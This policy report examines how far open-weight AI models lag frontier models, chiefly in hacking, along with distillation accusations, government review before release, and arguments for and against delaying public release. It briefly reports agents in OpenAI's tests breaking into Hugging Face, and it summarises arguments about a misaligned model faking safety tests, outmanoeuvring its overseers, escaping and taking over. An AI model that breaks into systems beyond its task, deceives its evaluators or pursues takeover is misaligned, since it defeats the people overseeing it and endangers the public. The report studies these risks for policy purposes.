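In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview in their ability to build complete attacks had arrived, and named GLM-5.3. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about 143 days after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before that release, so the full gap was about 185 days, or six months. GPT-5.5 had arrived only 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, but OpenAI did not publish its weights.

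### Why the estimates differ

The best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many test scores. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

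The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's main score had to be higher, the gap would be six months. The two definitions give different dates for catching up with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which scored 150. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148 in January 2026, well within the margin of error. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 152 in April.

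The measured gap between closed and open-weight models depends on the choice of tests. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of a series of score thresholds. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, or accidentally trained them on some of the questions.

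The private tests could also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty setups at those companies can lower the scores. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised the closed models' scores. But Epoch AI likewise notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and concludes that its own figure may be too low.

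The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulations. The overall lag was still shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released from January to September 2025.

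Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is vary widely. Transformer reported that V4 was three to six months behind, AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks, and CAISI put it about eight months behind on tests in five fields. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet on general ability, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out.

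That last figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither its score nor the closed model's had changed. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate for release day will be lower than an average over several months.

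| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter definition |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
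| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

These figures do not show a clear trend. The 17 benchmarks suggest that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026. In October, however, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implied a shorter gap of under five months.

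All these estimates describe gaps that an open-weight model has already closed. A government deciding about a new model needs to know how long the next gap will last, which could be longer if the new model is a large jump in ability. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jumps it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Falling cost

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of using AI to reach a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The drop was much faster than average on one test of PhD-level science, where the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

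Open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated an average cost of $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The hardware needed to run capable models also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

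A rival developer has to pay to train a model as well as to run it, and training gets cheaper as chips improve and algorithms need less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two results. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including those already in the lead, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

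Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training and another spends $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. The smaller company reaches the larger one's original level after

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

By then the larger company's $1 billion buys what $10 billion would have bought at the start. The larger company is still ahead by the same factor of ten, but a company with a tenth of its budget can now afford the capability it had at the start.

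The older capability remains just as dangerous even if the leader stays ahead. A criminal can break into a hospital's computers with a model that is good enough for the job, even if a much better one exists. The better model helps the hospital only if someone uses it to strengthen the hospital's defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the companies that invest the most will usually discover new capabilities first. They therefore consider it especially important for those companies to test for dangers and share what they find, and for governments to prepare for the capabilities to spread.

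Efficiency alone doesn't explain why followers catch up in months. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 11 times less computing power to train than GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an 11-fold reduction would take about 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score in less than six months. Its developers must have had other advantages, such as published research, faster progress in algorithms, better data or answers from stronger models.

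### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower get some of the results of a leader's work without repeating that work. Developers routinely distill their own models. US companies object when competitors do this to their models in breach of the terms of use.

In a joint warning on distillation published in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. According to the agencies, distillation was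 the core of the companies' strategy and made their development significantly faster and cheaper.

The alleged amount is large for fine-tuning but small for training a model from scratch. Five billion tokens would be less than 1% of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their small research models. Distillation on this scale could teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, but the follower would still have to build the base model.

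The agencies did not publish the records behind their accusations, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have given the wrong period.

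The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If this is true, it shows how quickly distillation can work. By 17 July, when Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 20 days, not counting its suspension in June, though Moonshot could have kept training Kimi K3 until it published the weights, which it planned to do at the end of July.

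Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both companies would benefit from action against cheaper competitors, but they can see evidence in their own records that outsiders cannot. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the US tried to restrict Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

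Distillation requires answers from the stronger model, so a rival cannot distill a model that only the developer's staff can use. Withholding the model may therefore lengthen the lag, as in the last column of the table of holding times. A limited release offers some of the same protection because the developer has fewer customers to watch. Blocking a rival is harder after general release. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a congressional committee found that Chinese companies had kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls. Martindale adds that rivals can buy other people's conversations with a model, which the developer is unlikely to detect.

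The US agencies advised developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could spoil the copiers' training data, but a developer that wrongly suspects a paying customer would give that customer worse answers.

Withholding a model achieves less if another developer sells a comparable one. Despite Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview and Fable 5, Z.ai produced a model with similar results on at least one hacking test. The US agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and Z.ai also had its own practice environments for hacking, neither of which Anthropic could prevent by limiting its own models.

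### Computing capacity and secrecy

Chinese AI developers have far fewer chips than US developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

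A developer with less computing capacity can run fewer experiments and waits longer for a large training run. It can also serve fewer customers, as DeepSeek found when it released V4 Pro. But the chip shortage has not kept Chinese open-weight models from getting within months of the frontier. The shortage probably delays the first copy of a capability more than it delays the spread, because anyone with enough chips can run the weights once they are public, including people in countries without a shortage.

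Secrecy makes a follower repeat more of the work. OpenAI described GPT-2 publicly in 2019 but withheld the largest version, and two former students built their own in about six months. A developer that keeps its methods secret denies rivals such a description, although employees who change jobs take some of the knowledge with them. Rivals that learn only that a capability is possible still know which problem is worth working on. If the developer keeps the whole model secret, as Anthropic has with Model 2, rivals may not learn that the capability is possible.

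Private models also make the measured lag too short. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test scores, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company's best private model is three months ahead of its best public one, an open-weight model four months behind the public model is about seven months behind the private one.

### Attackers with cheap models

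Open-weight models can already carry out serious attacks in experiments. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 on fixes to the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaw from each fix, then built a working attack on it. It succeeded against six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit if users receive the fixes late.

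Attackers have also started using such tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. At the end of October, after several critical flaws had come to light, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited Nathan Lambert's earlier, more relaxed view. Lambert took the many disclosures as a sign that the danger from AI was becoming real, but also saw the strain on emergency security teams as evidence that defenders were responding.

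The best evidence of a wider effect comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing alone does not show that this model caused it. Buyers of resold access face no capability lag because they use the leading developer's own model, though its filters may still block some requests.

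The agency found nothing new in the attackers' methods. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of them. Attackers can evidently do damage with models well behind the frontier, so harm can begin before open-weight models catch up.

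## What do governments require before a model is used or released?

None of the main American or European rules requires a developer to get permission before it uses or releases a new model. The US government offers a voluntary review of up to 30 days, while California and the European Union mostly require reports due at release. Governments have more power after release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, and since August the European Commission has been able to make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market.

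### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify.

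The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release. It rules out using its section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Officials who find a danger can warn the developer, but the developer decides how to respond.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still be within the order. The period ends at the limited release, although news reports often say it ends at public release, which can be much later. If the order had existed in time for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it and 93 days before the public got a model of that class.

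Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May. A leaked draft would have let developers give the government access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. A limited release can last for weeks, so if the draft counted the 90 days to general release, the final order may have cut less time than the drop from 90 to 30 suggests.

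The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the period is too short. The service also warned Congress that federal systems holding sensitive details of the strongest models would give attackers another target.

Trump also ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which to fix first. Project Glasswing was slowest at checking and fixing flaws, so the clearinghouse could help defenders more than a longer review would. But the service found that the Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested money for it.

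### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, but the White House did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

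The known details come from people who were briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It leaves out open models, for which a review before release matters most because nobody can recall published weights. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model.

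During the review, the framework would also require the developer to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it, Axios reported. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then, staff may have been using a model for weeks, as Google's staff had with Gemini 4 Argon. The review is also tied to a planned release, so a developer has no obvious reason to submit a model it never intends to release, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July.

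GPT-6 Astra went through the voluntary review before its launch on 3 September. Sam Altman called it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered the reassurance that officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web (2026) responded that this meant less than it seemed to, because the launch did not need government approval. Officials may have found nothing wrong, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review was.

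### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to impose a licence requirement on one company.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone | 3 |
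| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 22 |

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The department could therefore act within days, but no other department had to check its reasoning.

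According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter's legal basis is doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that using a hosted model is an export.

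Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's country. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could argue that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay's counterargument is that the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreign national inside the US as an export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

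The department has a better case when someone works directly with the weights, which according to the essay is probably a release of technology. This matters for internal use because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order may therefore have a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's staff than for its customers. It did not stop American employees from using the models, however.

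It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the shutdown, because the government has not published its evidence. Kessler said the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic reported that government researchers at CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The new filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests.

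The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced models in return for lasting commitments. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised early access to models that clearly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, but did not commit to a specific number of days.

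### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

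OpenAI complied and opened a limited preview on 26 June. AsiaOne reported about 20 approved customers, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and defenders. OpenAI accepted the limits because it saw them as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

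That release came on 9 July, so the preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted its restrictions, but a White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

Two days after the general release, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from the unreleased research model, which the limits on GPT-5.6 did not cover.

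### Voluntary in law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Kessler gave the critics some support. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not use the voluntary route.

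The critics' description fits the events of June better than the White House's. OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up two weeks after the government shut down a rival's product. A company can legally refuse such a request, but it risks losing its customers overnight. But the pressure depends on a disputed reading of export law, which a court could reject.

The decision time this kind of power provides also varies widely. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Officials asked for no changes to GPT-6 Astra, and they acted against Fable 5 only after its launch, when they learned of a bypass. Developers cannot plan around this, and neither can hospitals or banks that want time to repair their software before a strong model is released.

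### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the same time as it makes the model available to outsiders. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not trigger this requirement. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no waiting period between the report and the release.

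Unusually, SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they review risks before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The company therefore still makes the decision, though the state requires it to have a procedure. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to limited release in 42 days, so that whole period could fall between two summaries sent three months apart.

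A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft, even though that is the event that most shortens everyone else's time to decide. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify.

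California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 but cannot use the law to hold back a model because it is dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped the ban in amendments that brought the law close to California's SB 53. The law gains time mainly by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours. That could give officials 12 more days than California's ordinary deadline, but only after an incident has happened.

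### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer first has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive before the model is finished and before staff use it. But the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the number of operations is a poor guide to what the model can do.

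Most other duties apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market. The Act largely exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Developers and regulators could dispute whether this covers a model that helps to build the next commercial one. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5 was for a time, may never reach the EU market.

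Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and supply an interim one on time. They also agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, which leaves the decision to the developer.

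The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but few outside evaluators have had that long. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, nearly all of the American review period, though the European figure is a suggested minimum and the American one is a maximum. The code is stricter than SB 53 on theft. Signatories report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model is involved, whether or not anyone was hurt.

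The European Commission does not approve models before release, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, for example when the documents are insufficient. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it, though a recall cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models put on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

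### How much have European rules delayed releases?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, looked for delays in 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total of 68 cases is about the sum of the EU and UK figures, so the study seems to count a model twice if its developer delayed or withheld it in both places.

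The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Most of these involved data protection law, especially the use of personal data for training. Image, audio and video features seemed to face more obstacles than text. Nine cases appeared to have a different main cause, such as a lack of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product. The attributions rest on public sources, and a company may have several reasons for a delay or prefer to blame a regulator.

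The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the study ended. The result therefore cannot show whether enforcement will cause delays.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the strongest model. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use it through Anthropic's API from the start. The four companies did not delay any public release in either market in the first five months of 2026, before the American order ended access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Europeans.

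Little of this was useful decision time. Data protection authorities were mostly asking whether a company could lawfully use personal data, which has little to do with whether the model could break into a bank's computer systems. Many attackers can use a model once it is on sale in the US, so keeping it out of Europe gives European defenders no head start and can leave them without a tool that attackers elsewhere already have.

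### Which rules act before internal use?

Only the EU notification can regularly fall due before staff start using a model, and it does not delay that use. SB 53 comes closest to regulating the decision to start, through the procedure that each large developer must publish, but nobody outside the company has to agree before staff use the model.

| Rule | Trigger | Time it gives | Who can say no? | Does it act before internal use? |
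|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | The developer offers a model before limited release | Up to 30 days | The developer | Usually not, but staff access is reportedly limited during the review |
| US export-control letter | Commerce sees a risk | None, with immediate effect | Commerce | Possibly, for foreign staff |
| SB 53, model report | Release to outsiders | None | The developer | No |
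| SB 53, safety framework | Release or extensive internal use | Whatever the developer's procedure allows | The developer | Yes, as a check by the company on itself |
| SB 53, risk summaries | Assessment of risk from internal use | None, with summaries about every three months | Nobody | Not necessarily |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Release, or an incident | None before release, 72 hours to report an incident | The developer | No waiting period |
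| AI Act notification | Computing power used or planned for training | None, with notice due within two weeks | Nobody | Often, but work can continue |
| EU Code of Practice | Development and release in the EU | At least 20 business days suggested for most evaluations | The developer | Partly, through its own risk checks |
| AI Act enforcement | The Commission finds a risk or a breach | No fixed period | The Commission | No |

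## Does delaying public release make people safer?

Delaying a release can protect people from some kinds of misuse for weeks or months if defenders use the time to prepare. It does little to reduce dangers that begin inside the company, and it may make some of them worse. Nobody has measured the net effect, so people who agree about most of the evidence can still reach opposite conclusions.

### Adaptation buffers

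The case for delay is that criminals cannot misuse a model that only its developer and a few partners can reach, while defenders can use it to find and repair weak points or prepare in other ways for what it can do. Defenders have until someone else builds an equally capable model. Open-weight models have mostly taken two to ten months to catch up.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, named this period in 2025. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls it an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when that ability is widely available. If F is the date of the clear forecast and W the date of wide availability, then

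adaptation buffer = W − F

Decision time is how long someone has to make a choice about a model. It differs from the buffer, which is how long everyone has to prepare for a capability, whichever model has it.

Withholding a new model can delay W, and better forecasting can move F earlier, even to before the model exists. In 2025, Toner thought F had already passed for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

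Toner's examples of preparation go beyond fixing software. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

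Toner does not want to withhold dangerous models forever. Matching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a permanent ban would have to cover ever smaller developers and eventually home computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium gave inspectors something physical to control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limits on the spread of AI also block beneficial uses.

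The argument for a buffer assumes that people use it. For hacking, a fairly clear buffer began with the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview and ended within five months, at the latest with the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Two months after that, volunteer maintainers were still far behind on repairs. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. New techniques could also suddenly make the models attackers already have better at hacking.

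### The gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, makes the opposite case. It is mainly about the dangers of a misaligned AI taking over and of a small group using AI to seize power.

In this argument, a company uses a model for AI research, where it helps build a stronger successor, and then releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats. The takeover would follow a release, but the earlier model would already have shaped the successor's goals, so a safety check just before release would probably come too late.

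The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, years after people last had a chance to stop it.

According to the post, a company's policy of never releasing a model able to take over is very unlikely to work. The model might pass its safety tests by pretending to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful, and the weights could still escape or be stolen.

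On this view, delay also causes harm. If the public sees only models that are months old, voters and officials have less time to understand what is coming. Outside researchers cannot study the strongest models or use them for safety work, and the few people with access gain power over everyone else. A limited release to researchers, officials and businesses would help somewhat, but the post's guess is that it would miss most of the benefit of a public release.

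The post tentatively concludes that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It says the effect is unclear over the following one to five years, and that in the long run delay probably makes misuse worse because society gets less practice. It also concedes that faster research by rivals is "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, and that delaying release could be a good first step towards slowing development itself.

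The post lists California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the rules that could widen the gap, but there is little evidence for this so far. SB 53 sets no waiting period, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that Anthropic and OpenAI could release such models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

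Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to estimate how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one from late February to late September 2026. The lead averaged about 5 points on the company's index of test scores. It rose to 5.4 points when Brinton accounted for the weeks in which Fable 5 was switched off, so the government's order against that model widened the gap.

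The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that preparing a model for customers slows down research because it takes a great deal of work on filters, interfaces and legal questions. Customers may also matter less to the companies than they used to. Patel cites an estimate from a leaked investment letter that Anthropic itself now accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from under 10% in the first half of the year (quoted in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*).

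### What people learn from a release

OpenAI has argued for gradual release for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends deploying successively stronger models so that people and institutions can understand them, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why the company had become less cautious than it was with GPT-2. OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap from toy systems to world-changing ones. If that were right, developers could only practise for the leap by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steps, in which people learn from each model how to make the next one safe. Delaying release can still expose the public to a sudden leap, because a company that skips several releases delivers all the improvements at once.

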